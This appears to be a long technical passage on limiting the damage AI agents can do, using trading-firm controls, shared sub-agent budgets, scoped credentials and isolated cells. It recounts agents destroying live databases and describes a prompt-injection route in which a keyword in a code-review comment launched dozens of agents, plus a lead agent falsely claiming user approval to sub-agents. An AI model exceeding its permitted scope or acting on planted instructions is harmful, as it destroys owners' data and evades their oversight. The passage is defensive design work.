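AgentCore's rate limits fail open by default, meaning that requests go through if the limiter breaks. They also let a request through if the gateway can't determine a value that the limit depends on, such as the user's group. AWS warns customers not to rely on rate limits alone for security. Failing open makes sense for sharing capacity, because a fault in the counter would otherwise interrupt every customer's work. But it is a poor way to contain damage, because an overloaded system could lose its counter just when an agent is out of control, and an attacker might overload the counter on purpose.

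When the shared counter is down, reads of harmless data can continue for a while, but payments and permanent deletions should stop. For actions in between, each gateway server can keep its own small allowance for outages. If ten servers each allow two reversible changes a minute, together they allow 20 a minute until the counter returns. The system should then add these changes to the main count so that the agents don't get a second allowance.

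In AgentCore, hard caps are better placed in the rules than in the rate limits. The rules block anything they don't expressly permit, and if any rule depends on a session's history, a request without a session identifier fails. A quota at the service adds protection if the gateway lets too much through. Before relying on these limits, an operator can send a test request that lacks the expected user or group and disconnect the counter in a test system. If a payment still goes through, that limit fails open.

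## Order limits at trading firms and the Knight Capital loss

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million because one of its programs kept trading on customer orders that it had already filled. Knight had position limits and staff watching its positions, but no control that would block further orders. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

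### How the router lost count

The program was a router called SMARS. It split each customer order, known as a parent order, into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, had kept a running count so that it stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to an earlier point in the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked.

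In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. It wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes/no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody reviewed the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review.

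On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer counted executed shares and so kept sending child orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million executions, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

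The average execution was only about 100 shares, so a cap on order size would have let nearly all the orders through. The damage came from the number of orders, which produced almost 1,500 executions a second and cost Knight about $10 million a minute.

Staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and those servers then began running Power Peg too. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

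### Why the existing controls did not stop it

Knight checked orders for mistakes at several points, but most of the checks came before the router. The 212 customer orders were genuine and passed those checks. The router had a price limit, but it didn't apply to these orders because they had arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction.

The unwanted trades collected in an account for executions that Knight's systems couldn't match to an unfilled order. The account had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders. The positions grew to about $6.65 billion, over 3,300 times the limit. At their average rate of growth, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight lost about 7% of the value of the positions, and the same percentage loss on $2 million would have been $140,000. A working limit would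 have let through somewhat more than $2 million, because some orders would already have been sent.

Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened. Senior staff saw the large positions building up at the open, but the tool had several weaknesses:

- It sent no automatic alerts and could not stop orders.
- It did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them.
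- It lagged when volume was high, which made its figures inaccurate that morning.

The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

From about 8:01, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

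Knight had a loss-triggered automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies, but it had not applied the idea to the router. In its compliance reviews, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when another of its systems traded on leftover test data. Knight fixed that system but didn't look for the same weakness elsewhere.

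### Comparing output with input

The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a check allows a new child order only if:

**shares executed + shares in outstanding orders + shares in the new order ≤ shares the customer ordered**

Suppose a customer orders 1,000 shares. The router has bought 600 and has orders for another 300 waiting at exchanges, so it may send an order for at most 100 more. If the check ignored the outstanding orders, the router could send an order for 400 and end up with 1,300 shares.

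The check has to keep its own count, outside the program it checks. Another part of Knight's system had detected that the customer orders were filled, but it didn't send that information to the router.

ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, has since issued non-binding guidance on algorithmic trading that covers this fault. Under the guidance, firms should limit individual child orders and also check their running total against the parent order, to prevent loops.

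Capping an agent's actions at the quantity requested is one of the most useful ideas to take from trading, because it doesn't require guessing what a normal volume is. If an agent has a request for ten laptops, the purchasing system can refuse an eleventh, however often the agent retries.

Many tasks don't specify a number, though. "Clean up the old test files" could mean 20 files or 20,000. The agent can first list the files it plans to delete, and once a person or a separate program approves the list, the system allows only those deletions. A file that was listed and approved by mistake would still be deleted.

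### What Rule 15c3-5 requires before an order is sent

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of loss in November 2010, and it applied to Knight from July 2011. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system. Their controls must be reasonably designed to reject:

- orders that would take a customer above a preset credit limit, or the broker's own trading above a preset capital limit
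- orders outside set limits on price or size, either singly or over a short period
- orders that look like duplicates
- orders that break rules the broker must check in advance, such as a ban on trading a particular security

Under the rule, brokers set their own limits. According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker should be able to show why it chose a threshold and how that threshold meaningfully limits its exposure. Orders count towards the limit when the broker submits them. Sending an excessive order and immediately trying to cancel it does not comply, because the exchange might execute it first. By the same reasoning, an agent system does not enforce a payment limit if it sends an excessive payment and then tries to recall it.

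The broker must also keep control of the limits, so customers can't raise their own. If an order hits a credit or capital limit, the broker may change that limit, but it must follow its procedures and record the reason.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. Its chief executive had signed the required annual certification less than five months before the loss. The certification confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply, although the chief executive believed it covered the controls themselves.

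### What the EU standard adds

The EU's rules are more specific about the types of control. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires the following from firms that trade by algorithm. The last column gives the closest equivalent for an agent.

| Control | What it does in trading | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks or cancels orders outside a price range | Refuse purchases far above the usual price |
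| Maximum order value and volume | Blocks unusually large orders | Scope cap |
| Message limit | Limits how many orders, changes and cancellations a firm sends | Rate limit |
| Execution throttle | Disables the system after a set number of repeated executions | Halt after a set number of similar actions |
| Kill functionality | Cancels any or all unexecuted orders at every exchange | Cancel all queued emails, payments and jobs |

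After an execution throttle trips, the system stays off until a designated employee turns it back on. If Knight's router had stopped after 100 executions for any one customer order, the 212 orders could have produced at most 21,200 executions, about half a percent of the actual number. But a genuine order for 50,000 shares, filled 100 at a time, would need 500 executions and cause a false trip. Comparing executions with the size of the parent order avoids this, because the limit grows with the order.

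To cancel orders selectively, a firm has to know which algorithm and which trader or client sent each one. Agents' actions need similar labels that identify the agent and the task, or an operator may have to cancel everyone's work to stop one agent. Cancelling does not reverse completed actions, so it would not have undone any of Knight's 4 million executions.

The regulation also requires real-time alerts within five seconds. At Knight's average speed, five seconds meant about 7,400 executions and $12 million in new positions, so even a prompt alert needs an automatic limit alongside it. Firms must also reconcile their trading logs with records from exchanges and other partners. Similarly, comparing an email agent's log with the mail provider's may reveal messages that the agent's log missed.

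### When firms set or override limits badly

The rules have not prevented later failures. In August 2013 a configuration error at Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to exchanges. According to the SEC (2015), the bank had circuit breakers that blocked outgoing messages when the message rate got too high, but an employee lifted several of these blocks. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) adds that the employee believed he had the authority to lift them and that no one objected.

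The EU standard allows exceptions only for a specific trade, on a temporary basis and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify each exception, and a designated person must authorise it.

Merrill Lynch set its order limits too high to be effective. For example, the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a limit of 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, which made the limit about 63 times the daily volume.

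Citigroup's London business had a more complicated failure in May 2022. A trader who wanted to sell $58 million of shares typed the amount into the wrong field and created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The UK regulator's account, the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), explains what the controls did:

1. The system showed 711 warnings in one pop-up, with only the first 18 lines visible. The trader overrode all the warnings that could be overridden.
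2. Hard blocks, which a trader can't override, stopped $248 billion of the orders.
3. Further controls blocked another $7 billion, and the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that spread the sales over the day.
4. Other controls suspended orders worth $163 billion while the algorithm was running.
5. The trader cancelled the rest 14 minutes after placing the order. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

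The limit for each stock was $2 billion, and the average order was about $1.3 billion. The basket contained 349 stocks, so the limit would in principle have allowed a total of $698 billion. This is another form of the splitting problem. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* confirms that a hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped all $444 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had capped the total value of baskets since 2013.

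Comparing output with input would not have caught Citigroup's error, because the input itself was wrong. The algorithm's slowness helped by giving the trader time to notice the error and cancel the order.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

Trading limits carry over most easily to agents that spend money. A purchasing agent's orders have an item, a quantity, a price and a supplier, and the company can send all its payments through one provider. A program can then add up the spending and refuse any order that would exceed the limit, regardless of the agent's reason for placing it. The same kind of check works when an AI model chooses a financial firm's trades. The ESMA guidance tells firms to consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals when designing order controls, but those controls still act on ordinary orders.

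An agent that manages servers is much harder to limit this way. It may delete a disk, edit a firewall rule and restart a database within a minute, and these actions have no common format or price. A one-line firewall change could cut off every customer and do far more harm than a 500-line change to a test system, which might affect nobody. The operator has to choose a unit for each type of action, and for some configuration changes no count measures the harm well. Those changes need a person's approval or a trial on a small part of the system.

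An agent's mistakes can also be harder to reverse than a trading firm's. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, so it lost about 7% of their value, and exchanges later cancelled or repriced many of Goldman's erroneous trades. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file destroys all of its value. If a company can afford to lose $140,000, a trading limit of $2 million might be low enough at Knight's loss rate, but a cap on permanent deletions would have to be $140,000 worth of data.

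FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warns in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that AI agents may act beyond what the user intended. The report suggests that firms consider how to track and restrict the agents' actions, but it does not propose specific limits.

Finally, an order can reach an exchange only through a firm with access to it, so regulators know where to require a check. But an agent may have a shell, a browser and several credentials, so the operator has to close the routes that bypass the gateway. Brokers have a milder version of this problem when they use separate controls at different exchanges. The SEC accepts separate limits if they add up to no more than the overall limit. A company that allows an agent $1,000 a day could set limits of $500 for card payments, $300 for bank transfers and $200 for cloud services. The agent then can't exceed $1,000 even if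 the three systems never communicate, but it also can't spend money left over from one route on another.

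## Sharing one budget among parallel agents and sub-agents

Separate limits add up to a known total only while the number of agents stays fixed. Many agents can start sub-agents to do part of a task, and those sub-agents may start more. If each new agent gets its own $10 limit, the money at risk grows by $10 each time.

If each agent may start five sub-agents, four levels can produce up to 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 sub-agents. In general, a fan-out of f to a depth of d produces f + f² + … + f^d sub-agents.

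| Depth | Sub-agents at a fan-out of five | Total if each may spend $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $50 |
| 2 | 30 | $300 |
| 3 | 155 | $1,550 |
| 4 | 780 | $7,800 |
| 5 | 3,905 | $39,050 |

Per-agent rate limits multiply in the same way. If 780 sub-agents can each delete 100 files a minute, together they can delete 78,000 a minute, nearly three times the speed of the September script. If the lead agent misreads its task, it may also pass the same error to all of them.

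The last row matches the default settings of OpenClaw, an open-source program for running persistent agents. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, each agent may have five active children, and sub-agents can nest five levels deep. A sub-agent that starts others gets its own allowance of running slots rather than sharing the main agent's. These settings allow up to 3,905 sub-agents, though few tasks would come near that number and most computers would run out of memory first.

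### Limits on depth, number and total work

Limiting depth does the most to stop this growth. With a fan-out of five, reducing the depth from four to one cuts the number of sub-agents from 780 to 5. By default, Codex allows a depth of one and six open agent threads. OpenAI's *Subagents* warns that a greater depth can turn broad instructions into repeated fan-out, and that the thread limit doesn't remove the cost risk. If each agent finishes in two minutes, six threads can still run 180 agents an hour.

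A limit on the total number of agents closes that gap. Claude Code can run workflows, which are scripts that coordinate many sub-agents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* gives limits of 16 agents at a time by default and 1,000 in total per run, the latter to prevent runaway loops. But 1,000 agents cost $500 at 50 cents each and $20,000 at $20 each, so the run also needs a limit on money, model tokens or deleted rows. Counting agents can also miss repeated work. Claude Code restarts a stalled agent up to five times, and the abandoned attempts still use model tokens.

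Some of Claude Code's other controls are only advice. By default, Claude aims for fewer than ten agents per workflow (fewer than five on the cheaper Pro plan), but a prompt can override this. A warning appears when a run schedules more than 25 agents or its projected use passes 1.5 million tokens, but the run continues. The ultracode setting, which makes Claude plan a workflow for every substantial task, turns off this warning and lifts a separate limit on how many sub-agents Claude can run at once outside workflows. Administrators can't forbid ultracode without turning off workflows, so a company that depends on a limit should also enforce it at a gateway.

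Who can start a fan-out also matters. Typing the word "ultracode" in a prompt starts a workflow. In earlier versions, the word also worked when another system passed a comment on a proposed code change into the conversation, so an outsider could have launched dozens of agents by including it in a comment. Anthropic has since restricted the keyword to prompts that a person types.

### Charging an action at every level

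Enforcing one budget across a whole tree of agents requires identifying which tree each action belongs to. Every action should therefore carry the identity of the agent, its parent, the task and the responsible person. The system counts the action against the budget at each level and allows it only if every level has enough budget left.

Suppose Maria gives a lead agent a task with a $50 limit. The lead starts a research sub-agent, which starts a worker, and the worker wants to buy a data file for $4:

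| Level | Limit | Spent so far | After the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | $10 | $1 | $5 |
| Research sub-agent and everything below it | $20 | $15 | $19 |
| Task | $50 | $41 | $45 |
| Maria, per day | $200 | $120 | $124 |

The purchase goes through. A second one for $4 would fail because it would take the research branch to $23, over its $20 budget, even though the worker would be at only $9. Starting another worker wouldn't help, since it would draw on the same $20.

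An agent must not supply these identities itself, or it could charge its spending to another branch. In OpenClaw, the program that hosts the agents records each sub-agent's parent and whether the request that started it came from the owner. If the record is missing, the sub-agent gets no owner access. OpenClaw uses these records to control access to stored memories, but a budget service could follow them from parent to parent to find every level it has to charge. The parent records also help an operator stop one faulty branch and leave the others running, because cancelling an OpenClaw sub-agent cancels everything it started.

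An instruction does not always come from the responsible person. A lead agent could tell its sub-agent that the user has approved a transfer when the user has not. Claude Code labels the prompts that a workflow script passes to sub-agents so that its automatic classifier doesn't treat them as requests from the user.

### One key for all agents

When agents share a key, the service they call logs them as a single caller. Suppose 20 agents share a key, each deletes 300 records, and one deletes the wrong ones. The log shows 6,000 deletions under one name, and without another record, the operator has to check them all. If each agent had its own key, the operator would have to check only 300. OpenAI includes agent identity among the controls on its own persistent agents.

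Agents can share credentials by default. An OpenClaw agent uses its own credentials first but can fall back on a shared set, and no setting prevents this. Any credential that could be used to do serious damage should therefore stay out of the shared set. If an outside service issues only one key per customer, a gateway can hold that key and require each agent to identify itself. The service still treats all the agents as one customer, but the gateway can count and log each agent's actions separately.

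### The budget race

Agents can overspend a shared budget when several of them act at the same moment. Suppose a task has $10 left, and five sub-agents are each about to make a call that costs $8. Each reads the $10 balance, makes its call and records the cost afterwards. Together they spend $40, which is $30 too much. With 50 sub-agents, the total would be $400.

An atomic reservation prevents this by checking the balance and subtracting the cost in one step that no other request can interrupt. In a typical database, a single statement does both:

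`UPDATE budgets SET remaining = remaining - 8 WHERE task = 17 AND remaining >= 8`

1. Five requests arrive together. The database applies changes to the same row one at a time.
2. The first request finds $10, leaves $2 and changes one row, so the system allows that call.
3. The other four find $2, which fails the condition. They change no rows, and the system refuses their calls.
4. If the first call ends up costing only $6, the system returns $2 and the balance rises to $4.

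The five sub-agents can now spend at most $8 between them. As with a single agent, the reservation has to cover the most the call could cost. Each reservation also needs its own identifier, so that a repeated message can't return the same $2 twice. If a worker, a branch and a task all have limits, the system should update them in one transaction. Otherwise a refusal at the task level could leave a charge against the worker for a call it never made.

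### Khan's delegation experiment

Khan reproduced the race with three sub-agents that each made one call to Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. The amounts below are in thousandths of a cent. A call cost 23, and the protected versions reserved about 31 for it. Khan ran each version 30 times:

| Version | Budget | Sub-agents allowed | Spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python counter, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 |
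| Python counter with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| Rust counter with a lock* | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed shares in Rust | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed shares in Rust | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 |

*This version used a shorter prompt, so its call cost only 1.

A lock lets only one sub-agent use the counter at a time, so each finishes its check and reservation before the next begins. The unprotected version overspent every time, and the three protected designs (one tested with two budgets) never did. The 30 runs were again nearly identical, so they show how the race condition works but not how often it happens in practice.

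The unprotected version overspent only when the three calls together cost more than the budget. It stayed within budgets of 69 and 100, so a test with a budget that large would have missed the fault. Anyone testing a shared budget should set it below the combined cost of the calls and start them all at once.

The protected versions avoided overspending partly by refusing work that the budget could have covered. At a budget of 60, each fixed share was 20, less than the 31 a call had to reserve, so no sub-agent ran. The locked counters let one sub-agent run and refused the other two, because two reservations of 31 don't fit into 60. If the others had waited for the first call to finish, the Python version would have had 37 left, enough for a second call.

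Khan's own program is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns a value. Spending or splitting a budget uses up the old value and produces a new one. The compiler rejected all three versions of the racing mistake that Khan wrote: giving one budget to two sub-agents, copying a budget, and reusing a budget after splitting it.

A correctly locked counter limits spending just as well, so Rust's advantage is protection against a programmer who forgets the lock. That protection covers only a single running program. Agents spread over several servers need a separate reservation service, which Khan sketched but did not build. Python frameworks account for roughly 70 to 80% of Khan's confirmed incidents, so a database transaction is more practical for most teams.

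### Fixed shares, a common pool or leases

Reservations prevent overspending but don't determine which agent gets the money. Suppose five sub-agents share $100. One needs $60 for a large job, and the other four need $10 each.

With fixed shares of $20, the large job stops a third of the way through while $40 goes unused in the other four shares. But fixed shares also limit what a faulty sub-agent can waste to $20. The lead agent's balance has to fall by the amount it hands out. If it hands out five shares of $20 and keeps its original $100, the total budget doubles.

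With a common pool, all five can finish. But one sub-agent in a loop could spend the whole $100 before the others start. The split can be uneven even without a fault. When Khan ran four sub-agents on a pool of five cents, they got 11, 6, 4 and 2 calls.

*Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a budget of model tokens that all of a Codex session's sub-agents share. When the budget runs out, Codex aborts the turn, which could leave work half finished. In Vaughan's example, a sub-agent reports its usage afterwards, so several running at once could probably exceed the budget.

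An account's usage limits can also act as a shared budget. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* says that requests from sub-agents count towards the same limits as the main conversation, so one large job can use up an allowance that its owner needs for other work.

A lease is a temporary allocation from the pool. A sub-agent might take $5 for ten minutes, ask for more when it needs it, and return what it hasn't spent when it finishes. If it crashes, the lease expires and the unspent money goes back to the pool. The large job could take twelve leases one after another, and the five sub-agents would never hold more than $25 at once.

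Expired leases can cause overspending. Suppose a sub-agent loses its connection while a $4 payment is in progress, and its lease expires. If the pool takes back the full $5, another sub-agent spends it, and the first payment then goes through, the two have spent $9 from a $5 lease. The pool should therefore take back only money that no work in progress might still use, and the payment service should refuse new payments on an expired lease. Leases also delay a halt, because the five sub-agents could still spend up to $25 after the pool stops issuing money, unless the operator can cancel their leases.

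| Method | What it wastes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | Money left in shares that were too large | A big job fails while the budget still has money |
| Common pool | Very little | One faulty agent spends everyone's money |
| Leases | Money tied up until its return or expiry | Two agents spend the same money after an expiry |

For a small group on one computer, a common pool with a maximum per agent is usually enough. A maximum of $60 would let the large job finish and still leave $10 for each of the others. Leases are worth the extra work when agents run on many servers and checking a central counter before every action would be too slow. Fixed shares suit jobs of similar size. They also suit permanent deletions, where containing one agent's mistake usually matters more than finishing the work.

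### Credentials that a holder can narrow but not widen

Sub-agents often inherit more access than they need. In Codex, a user's permission choices during a session carry over to new sub-agents, even if a sub-agent's own configuration sets different defaults. A sub-agent configured as a read-only reviewer could apparently gain write access this way.

A safer credential lets each holder add restrictions but never remove them. Macaroons, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, work like this. They rely on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a signature from which nobody can feasibly work out the key. For an agent that handles refunds, the steps could be:

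1. The refund service takes its secret key and computes a signature for the label "task 17".
2. It adds the condition "at most $50 per refund", using the first signature as the key to compute a second. It gives the lead agent the label, the condition and the second signature only.
3. The lead adds "only order 4411", computes a third signature from the second, and passes the result to a sub-agent without the second signature.
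4. When the sub-agent requests a refund, the service recomputes the chain from its secret key. It accepts the request only if the final signature matches and every condition holds.

The sub-agent can't remove the condition about order 4411, because it would need the second signature, which it can't derive from the third. Adding "at most $500 per refund" wouldn't raise the sub-agent's limit, since the $50 condition still applies. The lead can narrow the credential without contacting the service, which is convenient for sub-agents that exist for only a few minutes.

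But a macaroon doesn't count refunds, and the sub-agent could give copies to its own sub-agents, so the service still has to keep a running total for task 17 and reserve each refund against it. A stolen macaroon also works for the thief, so one of its conditions should be an early expiry time.

Many sub-agents don't need write access. Claude Code's built-in sub-agent for exploring code has no tools for writing or editing files. If a lead agent starts 20 sub-agents like this and two that can make changes, only those two have to share the limit on deletions.

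### A team of 1,000 agents

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran one lead agent and 999 helpers for 28.7 hours to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic assigned the roles, and the lead divided the work among the helpers. Each agent had its own sandbox without internet access. The sandbox's only outside connection was a gateway that carried the agent's calls to the AI model, the code repository and a shared database.

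The separate sandboxes also solved a problem of shared capacity. When Anthropic ran teams on a single machine, the limit was about 100 agents. At that size, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

The agents used the shared database to claim tasks and record finished work. Martin chose it partly because it could handle simultaneous writes from 1,000 agents. The same kind of database transaction can protect a budget, but these agents could write to the database themselves, so budget balances would have to be stored where only the gateway can change them.

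The lead also had a time budget, and the program running the team sent it 19 reminders of how much time was left. An earlier proof took roughly 6 billion output tokens, and the team used about a third of that, or 2 billion, an average of 2 million per agent. At an assumed price of $25 per million, the output alone would cost about $50,000, or $50 per agent. A cap of $100 per agent would leave room for the busier ones but let the team spend $100,000. Adding a shared cap of $60,000 would keep that room and limit total spending to much closer to what the team needed.

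## Dividing an agent's reach into isolated tenants, accounts and regions

Budgets and rate limits help little when a single action can destroy everything an agent can reach, so the reach itself, V in the bound, has to be small.

### Two losses linked to excessive reach

In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the live systems of an online course platform after adding a second website, which he was moving to AWS, to the platform's existing set-up. Claude Code had advised him to keep the two separate, but sharing a network saved $5 to $10 a month, he explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

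Grigorev managed both with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources and keeps a file listing what exists. That file was still on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began building duplicates. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the old file across. The agent started using that file, then ran Terraform's command to destroy everything listed in it, including the platform's database, network and servers. The automated backups disappeared as well.

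AWS found a copy of the database that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it a day later. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the mistake on the new laptop, which explains why the agent was deleting things. But the agent could delete the course platform only because the two projects shared an AWS account. If the new site had been in its own account, with a credential that worked only there, the command would have failed on the platform.

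A better-known case is disputed. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. Its unnamed sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026). The broadcaster, TV4, postponed the premiere from 22 November to 2027. But TV4 investigated, blamed human error and a failed backup, and said no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The raw footage survived. Aftonbladet reported that hundreds of days of editing work were lost, as cited in *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026).

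In either version of events, one mistake removed a whole season and left no usable backup. An agent helping with one episode needs write access to that episode at most. If it works on a copy, and a person moves the finished episode into an archive, it can't damage the rest of the season.

### How cells work

Cloud providers limit how far a fault spreads by dividing a service into cells, isolated copies that each serve only some customers. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) compares them to a ship's watertight compartments. Each cell has everything it needs to run, including its own servers and database. Ideally, cells don't call each other or share any data, and AWS encourages giving each one a separate account.

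A router in front of the cells uses a key, such as the customer number, to send each request to the right one. Every cell depends on the router, so a fault there can affect every customer. AWS therefore recommends limiting the router to finding the right cell and forwarding the request. A separate control plane creates cells, removes them and moves customers between them.

If a company divides 1,000 customers equally among 50 cells, a fault confined to one cell affects 20 customers, or 2%. Begg and Kang (2025) warn in *Transforming monoliths with cell-based architecture* that the cells have to be roughly equal for this to work. If one cell holds 400 customers, a fault there affects 40% of the company's customers.

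Each cell also has a fixed maximum size. When the cells are full, the company adds another instead of enlarging them, so growth doesn't increase the harm one fault can do. Smaller cells limit the harm further and are easier to test at full load, but there are more of them to run. A cell has to be big enough for the largest customer, who may need a cell to themselves.

For agents, the maximum cell size should depend on how much loss the company could recover from. If its staff could rebuild the records of 25 customers by hand but not those of 100, a cell should hold at most 25, which means 1,000 customers need at least 40 cells.

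Dividing customers into cells makes each failure smaller but does not by itself make failures rarer. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance per month of destroying all the data it can reach. A single agent serving all 1,000 customers would then destroy everyone's data in one month out of 100, on average. With 50 agents, each confined to a cell of 20 customers, at least one cell fails in about 39% of months, but all 50 would have to fail to lose everything. The average loss is ten customers a month either way. Most companies would prefer the frequent small losses, because they could survive losing 20 customers' data but not 1,000. But the calculation assumes that the agents fail independently, which is doubtful if they all use the same model.

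### Shuffle sharding

Shuffle sharding suits services in which any of several servers, or workers, can handle a customer's requests. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* gives an example with eight workers. If AWS divided them into four fixed pairs, a customer who overloaded one pair would interrupt service for the 25% of customers assigned to it.

With shuffle sharding, each customer gets two of the eight workers, which allows 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 combinations. If a customer on workers 1 and 4 overloads both, only customers with the same combination lose all service, about 1 in 28. A customer on workers 1 and 8 can still use worker 8 if its software retries when worker 1 fails. AWS's Route 53, which directs internet traffic to websites, assigns each domain four of 2,048 virtual servers. That gives about 730 billion combinations, enough for every domain to have its own.

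This works well against an agent that floods a service with requests. It is a poor way to contain an agent that wrongly deletes or reads data, because sharing a single worker may be enough to cause harm:

| Workers shared with the faulty customer | Customers, with four fixed pairs | Customers, with shuffle sharding |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 4% (1 of 28) |
| One | 0% | 43% (12 of 28) |
| None | 75% | 54% (15 of 28) |

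If sharing one worker is enough to expose a customer, fixed pairs expose 25% of customers and shuffle sharding exposes 46%. In a larger example from the software company Grafana, with 50 partitions and four per customer, two random customers have a 29% chance of sharing at least one partition. Agents that change stored data are therefore safer in fixed cells. AWS allows shuffle sharding inside a cell but not across cells.

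### Setting up cells for agents

The same division can limit agents, even if the company's software wasn't built in cells:

1. **Choose the boundary.** It should follow the agent's normal work, so that most tasks stay on one side of it.
2. **Issue one credential per cell.** The credential for cell 12 should work only on the data and servers of cell 12.
3. **Run a separate instance of the agent in each cell.** Each needs its own files, memory and conversation. An agent that handles two customers in one conversation may send one of them the other's data, even if every credential is correct.
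4. **Forbid credentials that work in several cells.** The service has to enforce this by refusing any request whose credential and data belong to different cells.
5. **Keep backups where no agent credential can delete them.**

The best boundary depends on what the agent does:

| Boundary | What one faulty agent can reach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | One customer's records | Support or billing agent |
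| Cloud account | Everything in that account | Agent that manages servers |
| Region | All customers in the region | Agent for a national branch |
| Environment | The test system or the live one | Coding agent |

A company can combine these forms of isolation. Suppose cell 12 holds the records of customers 221 to 240 in the live system. A support agent there can update customer 230's record, but the database rejects any request it makes for customer 305's. A coding agent gets a credential for the test system only, so it can't change either record.

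An operator can check the isolation by listing everything that each credential can change or delete. The most valuable list gives V for a single agent. The operator should also try the credential for cell 12 on cell 13 and confirm that it fails. The PocketOS agent used a credential from an unrelated file, so this check has to include old keys as well as the agent's intended ones. Separate cells also let an operator halt one agent while the others continue.

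### Keeping backups out of reach

Grigorev lost his automated backups because the command that deleted the database deleted them too. He has since added copies that Terraform doesn't manage and switched on protection against deletion. He points out that this protection can still be turned off from the command line, so an agent's credential must not have permission to do that.

Backups are safer in a separate account that copies data from the live database. No credential in the live account can delete anything from the backup account, so an agent that takes full control of the live account can destroy the live data but not the backups.

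Backups also need testing. Every night, an automated job now builds a new database from Grigorev's latest backup and checks that it can answer a simple query. This would reveal an unreadable backup, but it could easily miss wrong values an agent had written. The company also has to keep backups longer than it might take to notice a mistake. If an agent has been corrupting records for ten days and the backups go back only seven, every copy contains errors.

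### Shared routers and administrator accounts

A credential that works on the router or the control plane can undo all this separation and make V the whole company. An agent that could edit the router's customer list might send everyone's requests to the wrong cell, and one with administrator access could delete all 50 cells.

Agents should normally have no such access. If an agent has to create cells, its credential can allow it to create but not delete them. A scope cap on the router, such as 20 customers moved per change, limits mistakes by people as well as agents.

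Isolated systems can also affect each other when one takes over another's work. On 20 October 2026, a power failure shut down one zone of Google Cloud's London region. According to Google Cloud (2026), customers' work moved to the neighbouring zones, used up their spare capacity and caused errors there. Some control systems also depended on parts of the failed zone. The main disruption lasted just over six hours.

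Passing work from a failed cell to agents in other cells can spread the failure. The extra tasks could exhaust those agents' limits, and if a particular request caused the failure, it would cause trouble in the next cell too. It is usually better to let the work wait, and AWS did not design cells to take over for one another.

### Changes that reach every cell at once

On 12 June 2025, one faulty change disrupted Google Cloud worldwide. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report. The fault was in Service Control, which checks permissions and quotas for Google Cloud's customers, much as a gateway does for agents. On 29 May, Google had begun adding a new quota check one region at a time, but the new code ran only when a policy required it, and none did until 12 June. That day's policy change contained blank fields that the code could not handle. Google's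 systems copied the change to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed in all of them.

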